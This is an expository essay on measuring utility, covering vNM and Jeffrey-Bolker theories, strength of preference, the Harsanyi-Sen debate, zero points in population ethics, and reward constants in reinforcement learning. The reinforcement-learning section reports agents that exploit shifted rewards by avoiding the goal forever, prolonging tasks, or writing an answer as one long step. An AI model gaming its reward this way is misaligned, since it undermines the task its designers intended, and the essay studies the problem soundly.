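If utility is only a device for representing preferences between lotteries, then the choice of format is a convention, like the choice of unit, and we should read claims about differences as shorthand for preferences. "The step from home to the weekend is bigger than the step from the weekend to the fortnight" means that the agent prefers the weekend to an even chance of the fortnight or home. The agent has that preference whichever format we use, although we express it differently with v. "The flu has negative utility" has no such translation unless we add a reference point, so on this view no fact could make it true without one.

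Even if utility merely represents preferences, it need not be ordinal. Baccelli and Mongin separate that claim about utility from the claim that preferences merely order the options. Someone can accept the first and still believe that people prefer some things more strongly than others, in which case a utility function can represent those strengths too.

Suppose utility is a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire or how good an outcome is for someone. If a statement about utility fails the test, that shows only that we cannot tell from preferences between lotteries whether the statement is true. The quantity might still have a real zero that we have to find in some other way.

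Passing the test also proves less for a realist. If the agent's preferences fit both u and v, we need a reason to think the real quantity is the one whose average the agent maximizes. If the real quantity is v, the step from the weekend to the fortnight really is the bigger one. The dispute over the economist John Harsanyi's use of vNM utility to support utilitarianism is about whether we have such a reason.

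### Differences that need no cardinal scale

Some comparisons of utility differences hold on every function that orders the outcomes correctly. For example, the step from home to the month contains the step from the weekend to the fortnight, so it is larger on u, on v and on every other such function. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, uses such cases to correct the common claim that utility differences make no sense when utility is ordinal.

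The order of outcomes determines which of two utility differences is greater when one is a gain and the other a loss, or when one step lies inside the other. It does not determine this when the steps are consecutive, like home to weekend and weekend to fortnight, or when they partly overlap. Baccelli counts 24 possible orders of four options without ties, and finds that a third of them leave the comparison between two given differences open.

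Baccelli shows that the comparisons of differences that an order does settle already have all the standard structural properties except completeness, the requirement that every pair of differences be comparable. One of these properties is that if one step is at least as large as another, and the step after it is at least as large as the step after the other, then the first step and its successor combined are at least as large as the other two combined. Economists had regarded this property as an arbitrary addition to ordinal preferences.

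### A theorem with different transformations

Another theory of choice can permit different changes of scale, even if we keep averaging. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which people have preferences between propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990) explains the theory's attraction in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The vNM method requires people to consider gambles that may be causally impossible, such as a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather, whereas Jeffrey's theory lets them keep their actual beliefs about how the world works.

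Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A). If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

For example, the desirability of the swim is the average of its desirability with and without cramp, weighted by how likely each is given the swim.

Bolker's axioms require preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous. If A and B are incompatible, "A or B" must also rank between them, or level with them if they are equally good. Another axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions, A and B, are equally probable. We join each with a third proposition C that is better or worse, and see whether "A or C" is as good as "B or C". Impartiality requires the answer to be the same whichever C we use. Broome notes that the theory does not need the independence axiom. It requires a domain in which every proposition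 except the impossible one divides into finer propositions.

These preferences do not fix V up to positive affine transformation. We may replace V and P with

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d) and P′ = P × (cV + d),

under three conditions:

- ad − bc is positive, which preserves the order of the propositions.
- cV + d is positive for every proposition in the domain, which keeps the probabilities positive.
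- cV + d equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, which keeps the total probability at 1.

The new pair still satisfies the averaging formula because P′V′ = P(aV + b). P and PV are both additive over incompatible propositions, so P′ and P′V′ are too. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, give the version in which the certain proposition has desirability 0 on both scales, so b = 0 and d = 1.

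For example, suppose tomorrow will bring exactly one of four kinds of weather, and that further details don't affect desirability. Let a = 1 and c = 1/3.

| Weather | V | P | V′ | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | −2 | 1/4 | −6 | 1/12 |
| Rain | −1 | 1/4 | −1.5 | 2/12 |
| Cloud | 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 4/12 |
| Sun | 2 | 1/4 | 1.2 | 5/12 |

Both pairs of columns represent the same preferences. "Rain or sun" has a desirability of 0.5 on the original scale and (2 × (−1.5) + 5 × 1.2)/7 = 0.43 on the new one, and it ranks between rain and cloud on both. So the agent's preferences do not determine whether sun is as likely as a storm or five times as likely.

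Ratios of differences vary too. Going from cloud to sun raises V by 1, and so does going from storm to rain, so the ratio is 1. On the new scale the increases are 0.45 and 4.5, and the ratio is 0.1. A statement that passes the invariance test in vNM theory can therefore fail it in Jeffrey's.

The quantity that stays fixed is the cross-ratio, which combines four differences:

(V(cloud) − V(storm)) × (V(sun) − V(rain)) / ((V(sun) − V(storm)) × (V(cloud) − V(rain))).

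On the original scale this is (3 × 3)/(4 × 2) = 1.125. On the new one it is (6.75 × 2.7)/(7.2 × 2.25), which is also 1.125. To see why, take any two propositions X and Y. The transformation multiplies the difference between their desirabilities by

(ad − bc) / ((cV(X) + d)(cV(Y) + d)).

Each kind of weather appears once in the top half of the cross-ratio and once in the bottom half, so all these factors cancel.

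If desirability is unbounded both above and below, it is again unique up to positive affine transformation. A positive c would make cV + d negative for some sufficiently bad proposition, and a negative c would do so for some sufficiently good one. So c must be 0, which makes d equal to 1. The probabilities then stay the same, and V′ = aV + b. If desirability is bounded on only one side, c can still be nonzero, but only with one sign.

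Mongin and Baccelli find this repair artificial, since it puts a condition on the numbers rather than on the preferences they represent. They also discuss an alternative from the philosopher James Joyce, who adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely and requires these judgements to cohere with the preferences. In the weather example, the judgement that sun and storm are equally likely rules out the new scale. Joyce's approach restores the usual uniqueness but gives up the traditional aim of deriving both probability and utility from preference alone. Joyce accepts this because he thinks the rules of rational belief do not rest on the rules of rational desire.

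## What does a ratio of utility differences measure?

In the seaside example, the utility difference between home and the weekend is 1.5 times the difference between the weekend and the fortnight on every scale. We can explain this ratio in terms of gambling odds.

### Ratios as odds

Suppose y is exactly as good as a lottery that gives x with probability p and z otherwise, where x is better than z and p is between 0 and 1. Then u(y) = pu(x) + (1 − p)u(z). Subtracting u(z) from both sides gives

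u(y) − u(z) = p(u(x) − u(z)).

The rest of the distance from z to x is

u(x) − u(y) = (1 − p)(u(x) − u(z)).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

(u(y) − u(z)) / (u(x) − u(y)) = p / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds of winning the lottery. An agent who swaps the weekend for the lottery gives up the difference in utility between home and the weekend if they lose, and gains the difference between the weekend and the fortnight if they win. The agent is indifferent when p is 0.6, which is odds of 3 to 2, so the ratio is 1.5. Someone who needed a 90% chance of the fortnight to be indifferent would have a ratio of 9.

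The formula only covers steps that share an outcome, but we can compare any two steps with another kind of gamble. For any outcomes A, B, C and D, the inequality u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D) is equivalent to u(A) + u(D) > u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides gives the expected utilities of two gambles, so A exceeds B in utility by more than C exceeds D exactly when the agent prefers an even chance of A or D to an even chance of B or C. For example, an even chance of the month or home has expected utility 1, while an even chance of the fortnight or the weekend has 0.8. The agent therefore prefers the first gamble, which means the month exceeds the fortnight by more than the weekend exceeds home.

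We can measure how much larger one utility difference is than another by finding the probabilities that make an agent indifferent between two lotteries. If u(A) − u(B) is r times u(C) − u(D), the agent is indifferent between a lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1 + r) and D otherwise, and one that gives B with probability 1/(1 + r) and C otherwise. In the example, r is 5/3, so the probabilities are 3/8 and 5/8, and both lotteries have an expected utility of 0.75.

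### Two people who make the same choices

A ratio of 1.5 does not establish that the agent wants the first step 1.5 times as much as the second. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both make choices between gambles that fit u = √money. Each is indifferent between £25 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, since √25 = 5 and half of √100 is also 5.

Each extra pound matters less to Ben than the one before. Going from nothing to £25 matters as much to him as going from £25 to £100, and he has no further feelings about risk. Ana cares about every pound equally, so the second increase matters three times as much to her as the first. She accepts £25 because she dislikes risk.

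The odds formula gives a ratio of 1 for both Ana and Ben. That is the correct ratio of strengths of preference for Ben but not for Ana, and we could not tell the two apart from any choices they made between money lotteries.

Daniel Ellsberg separated these two ideas in a 1954 article. Earlier economists had often used "utility" to mean the intensity of a person's satisfaction, which made it easy to mistake von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function for a measure of that intensity. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) credits Ellsberg as the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the function.

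Economists still often treat the curvature of utility both as an attitude to risk and as a sign of how the agent perceives changes of different sizes, which is right for Ben but wrong for Ana. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) is one example.

### Comparing differences directly

If gambles cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, we could ask them about differences instead. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out what such answers must be like to yield a numerical scale. They start with two kinds of judgement, which of two outcomes is better and which of two steps between outcomes is larger, and impose eleven axioms. In words, the main requirements are:

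- Both kinds of judgement are complete and transitive.
- The step from x to y is as large as the step from y to x, so only size matters and not direction.
- If y lies between x and z, the step from x to y is smaller than the step from x to z.
- Adjacent steps add up, so two larger steps in a row make a larger combined step.
- Any two outcomes have another outcome midway between them.
- However small a step is, a finite number of steps no larger than it will cover any other step.

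An agent who meets all eleven conditions has a function, unique up to positive affine transformation, whose values order the outcomes correctly and whose differences order the steps correctly. We build it without using probabilities, by picking one step as the unit, halving it repeatedly, and counting how many of the small pieces fit into any other step.

The axioms do not specify how to find out which of two steps is larger, but Suppes and Winet offer several methods. One is the even-chance gamble described above, with a single event that the agent considers as likely to happen as not. Another uses money. If Jones owns goods y and v, and would pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace v with u, then the first replacement is at least as large a step. This assumes that Jones would pay more for a larger step, but not that the payment is proportional to the size of the step.

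In their most concrete proposal, an experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer, and offers to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she swaps the toaster, the difference in utility between the toaster and the waffle iron is at least as large as the difference between the waxer and the blender. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out to them that she is choosing between two pairs of appliances, so the method works only if the value of one appliance does not depend on which others she has. This condition probably holds for a toaster and a waxer, but it would not hold for bread and butter.

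They also defend simply asking people, and see little reason to be "ashamed of direct appeals to introspection" in fields such as welfare economics.

The choice of method changes Ana's scale but not Ben's, which is √money either way. Ana's scale is √money if we compare her steps using even-chance gambles, but linear in money if we ask her how much the steps matter to her. Both are interval scales that follow from the same axioms, so the axioms cannot settle which one measures strength of preference.

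### When do the two scales coincide?

Let u be an agent's vNM utility and let v be a scale of strength of preference. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give exact conditions for the two to be the same up to positive affine transformation. If every lottery has some sure outcome that is exactly as good, one condition is enough:

If y is as good as an even chance of x or z, then going from z to y changes utility by as much as going from y to x.

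Ben satisfies this condition. Ana does not, because she is indifferent between £25 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, although the step from nothing to £25 is worth £25 to her and the step from £25 to £100 is worth £75.

Under the condition, an outcome halfway between two others in u is also halfway between them in v. Repeated halving gives the same result for quarters, eighths and so on, and because u and v put outcomes in the same order, it also holds for every fraction in between.

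With only a few outcomes, there may be no midpoints to check. Suppose four outcomes have vNM utilities u of 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1 and strengths v of 0, 0.35, 0.6 and 1. No outcome lies exactly midway between two others on either scale, so the midpoint condition holds trivially. But the bottom step is larger than the top step on u (0.45 against 0.4) and smaller on v (0.35 against 0.4). (Bouyssou and Vansnick's example, with utilities 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, fails because 0.5 is midway between 0 and 1.) The general condition is that the even-chance test for comparing any two steps must agree with the agent's direct judgement of which is larger.

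Even that does not guarantee equal ratios when there are few outcomes. In another of their examples, three outcomes have u-values 0, 1 and 3 and v-values 0, 1 and 4. The upper step is larger on both scales, but it is twice the lower step on u and three times the lower step on v. Only a rich set of outcomes, like the one Suppes and Winet assume, determines the ratio of strengths.

The economist Maurice Allais maintained that the two scales must coincide whenever both exist. Bouyssou and Vansnick show that this does not follow from the existence of the scales. It does not even follow from a further condition that Allais proposed, which is that adding the same amount of v to every prize in a lottery adds that amount to the sure outcome that is exactly as good. For smooth scales on money, this condition allows u to be an exponential function of v as well as a linear one. (Ana violates it. Adding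 £75 to everything in her original choice gives £100 for certain or an even chance of £175 or £75, and she now prefers the gamble.)

When the scales differ, we can split risk aversion into two parts. Write u = β(v), where β is the function that turns strength into vNM utility. Differentiating twice with respect to wealth W gives

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−β″/β′).

The left side is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. The first term on the right comes from caring less about each extra pound. The second contains −β″/β′, which Bouyssou and Vansnick interpret as "pure" aversion to risk. Ana and Ben both have a coefficient of 1/(2W), but Ana's comes entirely from the second term and Ben's from the first.

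Bouyssou and Vansnick suspect that Ana is being unreasonable. She might explain the difference between u and v by regret, disappointment or trouble with judging probabilities. But they point out that the existing models of these phenomena conflict with the axioms of expected utility, which she is supposed to accept. They conclude that requiring u and v to coincide adds little to the axioms.

This gives Ana something to explain, but it doesn't refute her. Maximizing the expected value of √v satisfies every vNM axiom. She could say that she cares more about avoiding low levels of v than about reaching high ones, and the axioms allow this. If she is instead worried about the disappointment of losing, then "nothing, after losing a gamble" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing", and we should have treated them as different outcomes.

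### Experiments that measured both scales

Most of the early experiments Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between the two scales for the same person. When asked about these differences, participants attributed them to features of risk. But one of the studies, by McCord and de Neufville, found equally large differences between two vNM scales elicited by different methods. If two measurements of u differ as much as u and v do, we cannot conclude much from the difference between u and v.

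Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, looked for the cause of the problem. They interviewed 50 economics students near Paris individually and excluded three who gave erratic answers. The students chose between hypothetical sums in French francs (about six to the dollar).

To measure utility from choices, they used a procedure called the tradeoff method. Each student found the amount t₁ that made these two gambles equally good:

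- a one-third chance of t₁, and 1,000 francs otherwise
- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and 2,000 francs otherwise

Under expected utility, this indifference means that U(t₁) − U(5,000) = 2(U(2,000) − U(1,000)). The student then repeated the task with t₁ in place of 5,000 to find t₂, and so on up to t₆. The right-hand side is the same each time, so the six steps are equal in utility.

The second method used no gambles. Students named the amount that made the step up from t₁ as strong an improvement as the step from 5,000 francs to t₁, and continued in the same way. The average amounts were:

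| Utility | From gambles | From judged strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows match by design. None of the other differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.118 to 0.211.

Perhaps the students used the same rule of thumb for both tasks. To check, the experimenters asked the last 34 of them to name sure amounts they considered as good as particular gambles. According to expected utility, a one-third chance of t₆, with 5,000 francs otherwise, should be worth t₂. The students put it at 10,011 francs on average, which was not significantly different from t₂. A two-thirds chance of t₆ should be worth t₄, or roughly 18,000 francs. Their average was only 13,329 francs, a highly significant difference.

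Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, can explain the discrepancy. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Earlier studies had found that people on average give a probability of one third a weight of about one third, but give two thirds a weight of only about 0.51. With that correction, the gamble should be worth only slightly more than t₃, and the significant difference disappears.

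This changes what the odds formula measures. For the two-outcome gambles in this experiment, prospect theory gives the ratio of differences as w(p)/(1 − w(p)). At a probability of two thirds, this is 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, while the original formula gives 2, nearly twice the ratio that fits the students' other answers.

So the experiment suggests that strength of preference matches the utility curve we get after correcting for how people weight probabilities. It does not show that vNM utility measures strength of preference. In real people, much of what looks like a dislike of risk like Ana's may come from those weights.

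Finding no significant difference does not establish equality, and every average amount in the strength column after the first step is higher than its counterpart. Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute this to students giving too much weight to the first step, the standard for all the others. They also applied one weighting function to everybody, and they compared group averages because individual answers were too noisy. A group containing some people like Ana and others with the opposite attitude could produce the same averages. They acknowledge that the tradeoff method may prompt people to think about strength of preference, though the agreement with the corrected values of the sure amounts makes this less worrying.

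### Is vNM utility well-being?

The difference between Ana and Ben also matters in ethics. Harsanyi argued from plausible axioms that the overall good is a sum of people's vNM utilities. He took this to be a defence of utilitarianism, which says that the overall good is the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the two sums could differ, and John Weymark formalized the objection.

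Suppose two people are exactly like Ana, and their well-being is proportional to their money, as Ana's own judgements suggest. We can give £100 to one and nothing to the other, or £36 to each. The first option has more total well-being (100 against 72), but the second has more total vNM utility (12 against 10). Someone who adds up their vNM utilities is therefore not a utilitarian but closer to a prioritarian, who thinks benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If the two people were like Ben, and √money measured their well-being, adding up their vNM utilities would be utilitarian.

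Harsanyi replied that using someone's vNM utility to evaluate policies while refusing to call it a measure of their welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". This does not answer Sen, because the question is whether the numbers in the sum are the ones utilitarians were talking about, and if they are not, refusing to call them a measure of welfare hides nothing.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers more recent attempts to defend Harsanyi. Weymark accepts that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified, but denies that this feature gives a compelling ethical reason to treat vNM utility as cardinal. Another of Broome's proposals relies on judgements of strength of preference as well as the vNM axioms, so it adds the information that Sen said was missing.

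Sen and Weymark's objection assumes that "well-being" already referred to a definite scale, which vNM utility might or might not match. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questions this assumption in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She thinks the word was indeterminate between several scales, at least before the 1940s.

In one of Greaves's examples, someone asks whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length, and no if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage settles which packages are bigger, but not which are twice as big. Similarly, nineteenth-century utilitarians knew that some lives were better than others, but their usage may not have settled the ratios between differences in well-being. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise rather than changing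 the subject. He then argued that utilitarianism, in this precise sense, was true.

Greaves supports this by looking for other scales that "well-being" could have meant. One counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. Another uses whatever physical quantity in the brain determines happiness, such as how fast certain neurons fire. A third splits a life into parts like health and housing and requires their values to add up, using the same mathematics as the appliance experiment. Greaves finds problems with all three. Two changes that span the same number of distinguishable levels may not be equally important, nobody knows the physical basis of happiness, and the value of a house may depend on the owner's health. Rankings of lotteries are at least connected to how much a change matters.

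Greaves is right that Sen and Weymark need more than the mathematical fact that other scales exist. Both √v and v order Ana's outcomes correctly, but this alone does not show that either is her well-being. Sen appeals to introspection, and Greaves replies that claiming to know what a word means does not give it a meaning. Someone who invents the word "blorg" cannot find out by introspection whether the prime minister's house is blorg.

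But judgements about differences are unlike judgements about blorg. Greaves's list of rival scales omits the one that Suppes and Winet describe, which is based on people's direct comparisons of how much different steps matter. Their axioms constrain these comparisons, so a person's answers could violate them. The French students' answers also matched, on average, a utility scale obtained by other means. This suggests that their answers had some content, but it doesn't show that the scale measures well-being, since people want things for reasons other than their own good.

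The case against Harsanyi would be strongest if people's careful judgements about their own good satisfied these axioms but did not match their vNM utilities. We would then have two precise scales, and a utilitarian would need a reason to add up one rather than the other. Harsanyi could still call vNM utility "well-being", but the name would not be a reason to add it up.

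## When does utility have a real zero, and what goes wrong when it does not?

Preferences between lotteries don't determine a zero point for utility, so "the flu has negative utility" means only that the flu is worse than the outcome someone chose as zero. Staying at home also has negative utility if that outcome is a fortnight by the sea, and even the flu has positive utility if it is a week of torture.

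To get from "worse than something" to "bad", we need a fact that preferences between lotteries do not contain.

### Where a zero could come from

The simplest candidate is the status quo, which makes an outcome good if it improves on what the agent has now. This zero depends on the agent's current situation as well as their preferences. For a healthy person at home, the flu is a loss, but for someone in hospital with pneumonia, going home with flu is a gain, even if both rank all outcomes in the same way. Prospect theory gives this zero some psychological content, since people usually react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, and their choices can reveal where they divide gains from losses. But if a prisoner's terrible conditions stay the same, this zero treats that outcome as neutral even though it is bad.

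Bargaining theory sets zero at the disagreement point, the outcome the parties get if they fail to agree. Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over this point. The zero therefore depends on what would happen without a deal, and a threat can change that. When a mugger demands your money or your life, handing over your wallet counts as a gain because the disagreement point is your death.

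Jeffrey's theory has its own zero. A tautology, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", is certain to be true, so it is never news, and its desirability is usually set to zero. By the averaging formula, a proposition then has positive desirability exactly when the agent would rather it were true than false. This zero depends on what the agent expects. In the weather example, storm, rain, cloud and sun were equally likely and had desirabilities of −2, −1, 1 and 2, which average to zero. Suppose a forecast rules out storm and rain. Cloud and sun average 1.5, so when we move the zero there, cloud falls from 1 to −0.5. The agent likes cloud as much as before, but cloud is now bad news because the alternative is sun.

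The zero could also be the point between pleasant and unpleasant experience. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a zero point that separates good from bad experiences in language models. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they gave models pairs of conversations, asked which had made them "more happy / less sad", and fitted utilities to the answers. A model could give the same answers whether it enjoyed all the conversations or none, so the researchers needed a separate technique to locate the zero. They also asked for ratings from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither happy nor unhappy. That midpoint is a zero for pleasure only if the ratings reflect how the conversation felt. Williams argues that the experiments do not distinguish pleasure and displeasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

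Population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people will ever live, needs a zero for whole lives. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, collects several proposals:

- The level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.
- The level of a stretch of life that makes a longer life neither better nor worse when added to it.
- The level that lives approach as they get arbitrarily short.
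- The value of never existing.
- The level of the worst life in the outcomes under consideration.

The zero for the utility of a life could be set at a life exactly as good for the person as not existing, a life whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse, or the worst possible life. These can be different levels. Existing might be better for a person than not existing, even though adding that person makes the world worse. If some possible lives are worse than non-existence, the worst possible life falls below the level of non-existence. Philosophers also dispute whether we can compare a life with non-existence at all.

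Nebel also distinguishes choosing a zero from finding one. If two objects are each at 2 degrees Celsius, the sum of 4 degrees is the total of their distances above the freezing point of water, not a combined temperature. Similarly, if we simply decide to score some kind of life as zero, a total of utilities is a sum of distances from that kind of life. To call it a total of well-being, we need a reason to think that such a life contains no well-being.

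### When a missing zero changes a decision

Suppose different people's utilities share an interval scale, and we want to choose whichever of two outcomes has the larger total. If both outcomes contain the same people, we don't need a real zero, because moving the zero changes both totals by the same amount.

The zero matters when we compare totals with different numbers of terms. Two people at utility level 5 have a total of 10, which is more than the total of 8 for four people at level 2. If we add 3 to every level, the totals become 16 and 20, and the larger population has the higher total.

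Adding b to every level adds 2b to the first total and 4b to the second, so the larger population's total rises by 2b more than the smaller one's. It was 2 lower to begin with, so the totals are equal when b is 1, and the ranking reverses for any larger b. Changing the unit cannot reverse the ranking, because it multiplies both totals by the same positive number.

### The same reversal in reinforcement learning

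In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as possible. The total is summed over steps instead of people. Suppose the program can finish a task in one step worth 1 or in three steps worth 0.2 each. The short route has the higher total, 1 compared with 0.6. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, the long route has the higher total, 3.6 compared with 2.

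*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a more extreme example. A program moves around a grid and loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If each step earns 1 point instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

A constant is harmless if every possible course of action has the same length. With T steps, adding c to each one raises every total by cT. It is also harmless if the task never ends. In that case, programmers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. Adding c to every step then raises every total by

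c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the increase is 10 for every course of action. If the task can end early, the increase depends on when it ends. It is 1 if the task ends after one step and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if it ends after three.

Sometimes the data do not determine the constant. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short segments of behaviour, on the assumption that people tend to prefer the segment with more total reward. If both segments have ten steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds 10c to both totals, so c cannot be inferred from the choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that this method performs catastrophically badly on grid tasks of variable length unless something else fixes the constant.

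*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat a finished task as continuing forever with a reward of 0 per step. Every course of action then has the same infinite length, and zero is the value of a step spent after the task is finished. A step has positive reward if it is better than that. This is like using non-existence as the zero for the value of a life.

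Misplaced zeros also cause problems in imitation learning, where a program infers rewards from demonstrations. According to *DERAIL* (2020), many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to the end of a task. The program then prolongs the task if the learned rewards are positive, and ends it as soon as it can if they are negative. This bias can look like skill when prolonging or ending the task happens to be correct. *DERAIL* therefore includes two test tasks in which the program can keep moving between two states or exit. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a program that always stops early does well on the second and badly on the first.

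Experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) showed both problems. With positive rewards, the programs ran until the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked better where the only way to stop was to complete the task. Where there were other ways to stop, programs with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than those with rewards that could take either sign.

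Training a language model to reason can go wrong in a similar way. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a method that scores each step of an answer and subtracts a baseline from each score. If two answers had the same total score before the subtraction, the one with more steps had a lower total afterward. The model eventually learned to write its whole answer as one very long step.

### The neutral level and the critical level

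Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, follow the usual convention in population ethics and assign a neutral life a utility of zero. A fully informed, rational and self-interested person whose life fell below this level would prefer to have had none of their experiences.

By comparing a life's utility with the neutral level, we can tell whether the life is worth living for the person who lives it, but not whether adding that person makes the world better. For that, we need a critical level, α, at which adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse, provided nobody else is affected. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of u − α over everyone in them. Classical utilitarianism sets α to zero, the neutral level.

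| Critical level α | Two people at 5 | Four people at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 |
| −3 | 16 | 20 |

The last row has the same totals we got by adding 3 to every level. So if we move the zero without moving the critical level to match, we adopt a different moral view that favours adding some people whose lives are not worth living. If we add 3 to α as well, the ranking stays the same.

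When the critical level α is zero, a million people at 0.01 have a larger total than a thousand people at 5 (10,000 against 5,000). The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. To avoid it, Blackorby and colleagues recommend a critical level above neutrality. But then adding someone whose life is worth living can make the world worse. If α is 1, adding a hundred people at 0.5 lowers the total by 50, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 11. Adding one miserable person would then be better than adding a hundred people with lives worth living, which is also hard to accept.

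If we do without a zero and require the ranking of populations to stay the same under every common change of zero and unit, we restrict the levels at which adding a person can be neutral. Suppose everyone in a population is at level 5, and adding someone at level 3 would be neutral. The positive affine transformation that replaces each level x with 2x − 5 leaves the existing people at 5 but moves the new person from 3 to 1. Adding someone at 1 must then be neutral too, even though a person at 3 is better off than a person at 1. The same argument rules out every critical level except 5.

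So when everyone is equally well off, the critical level must equal their level. Blackorby and colleagues report that invariance, with some further axioms, leads to average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average utility. If everyone is in agony at −10, this theory favours adding people in slightly less agony at −8. Invariance also conflicts with the idea that whether it is good to add someone should not depend on people the choice does not affect. That idea requires the same critical level for every population, but invariance requires a critical level of 5 when everyone is at 5 and −10 when everyone is at −10.

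*Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (1999), by the same three economists, concludes that to avoid such impossibility results we need more information about utility when the population can vary than when it is fixed. Nebel finds the consequences of invariance on an interval scale unacceptable, and thinks we must either find a ratio scale for well-being or stop requiring invariance.

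### Norms for a neutral and an excellent life

Blackorby and colleagues propose to supply the missing information with two norms, which set everyone's utility at 0 for a neutral life and 1 for an excellent life. Suppose Ann's original utility function assigns 20 to a neutral life, 70 to an excellent life and 45 to her own life. Her normalized utility is (45 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 0.5. If Bob's function assigns −3 to a neutral life, 1 to an excellent life and 0 to his own, his normalized utility is 0.75.

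Two anchors fix a whole utility scale, so the norms turn separate interval scales into a single absolute scale. We can then compare people on that scale and apply any rule for ranking populations.

But this assumes that an excellent life is as far above neutral for Ann as it is for Bob, which neither person's preferences can establish. Nebel also worries more generally about giving particular levels ethical significance. If we may choose one level as zero, we could choose a second as one, and then there would be no changes of scale left for the invariance requirement to rule out. The norms fix both levels in this way, and they are useful only if we can say what makes a life neutral or excellent without relying on the verdicts we want the theory to give.

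### Could combining lives give a ratio scale?

Length has a real zero because we can lay two rods end to end, and the length of the combination is the sum of the two lengths. Measurement theorists call this way of constructing a scale extensive measurement. Suppose U is a scale on which combining objects x and y corresponds to addition:

U(x combined with y) = U(x) + U(y).

Suppose the value of two objects combined equals the sum of their separate values. Adding b to every value raises the combined value by b but the sum by 2b, so the equation still holds only if b is 0. Combination therefore gives a ratio scale, whereas mixing lotteries gives only an interval scale. An object has zero value if combining it with any other object leaves that other object's value unchanged.

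Such a scale exists if and only if the objects satisfy five axioms. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and how we group three objects when combining them must not matter. Independence requires that combining each of two objects with the same third object never changes their order. The Archimedean axiom rules out objects that are infinitely better than others.

Nebel considers several ways of applying this to well-being, and finds serious objections to each:

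- We could join stretches of a single life. Independence then implies that the order of the stretches doesn't matter, although many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines. The Archimedean axiom implies that enough barely worthwhile time would be better than any wonderful life, however long.
- We could put lives side by side in a population and ask how good the population is. This gives a sum only if the best population is the one with the most total well-being, which many people who talk about total well-being deny.
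- We could imagine one person living several lives in sequence. This may be impossible on some theories of personal identity, and someone with a good life might reasonably not want to live it again and again.
- We could combine the basic facts that make a life good or bad. If some goods consist in how the parts of a life fit together, we replace the facts with equally good ones that do not interact. We would need enough such substitutes to represent everyone's goods within one person's life, and Nebel doubts that they always exist.

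Nebel concludes that we cannot take sums of well-being for granted, though they may exist.

Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, assumes that well-being does satisfy the axioms and works out what follows. The objects are lives, each consisting of a person and an outcome in which that person exists, and we can compare the lives of different people. Nebel proves that classical utilitarianism is the only way of ranking outcomes that meets four conditions:

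- If the same people exist in two outcomes and all of them are better off in one, that outcome is better.
- For a fixed set of people, it does not matter who has which life.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the lives in them compare and combine.
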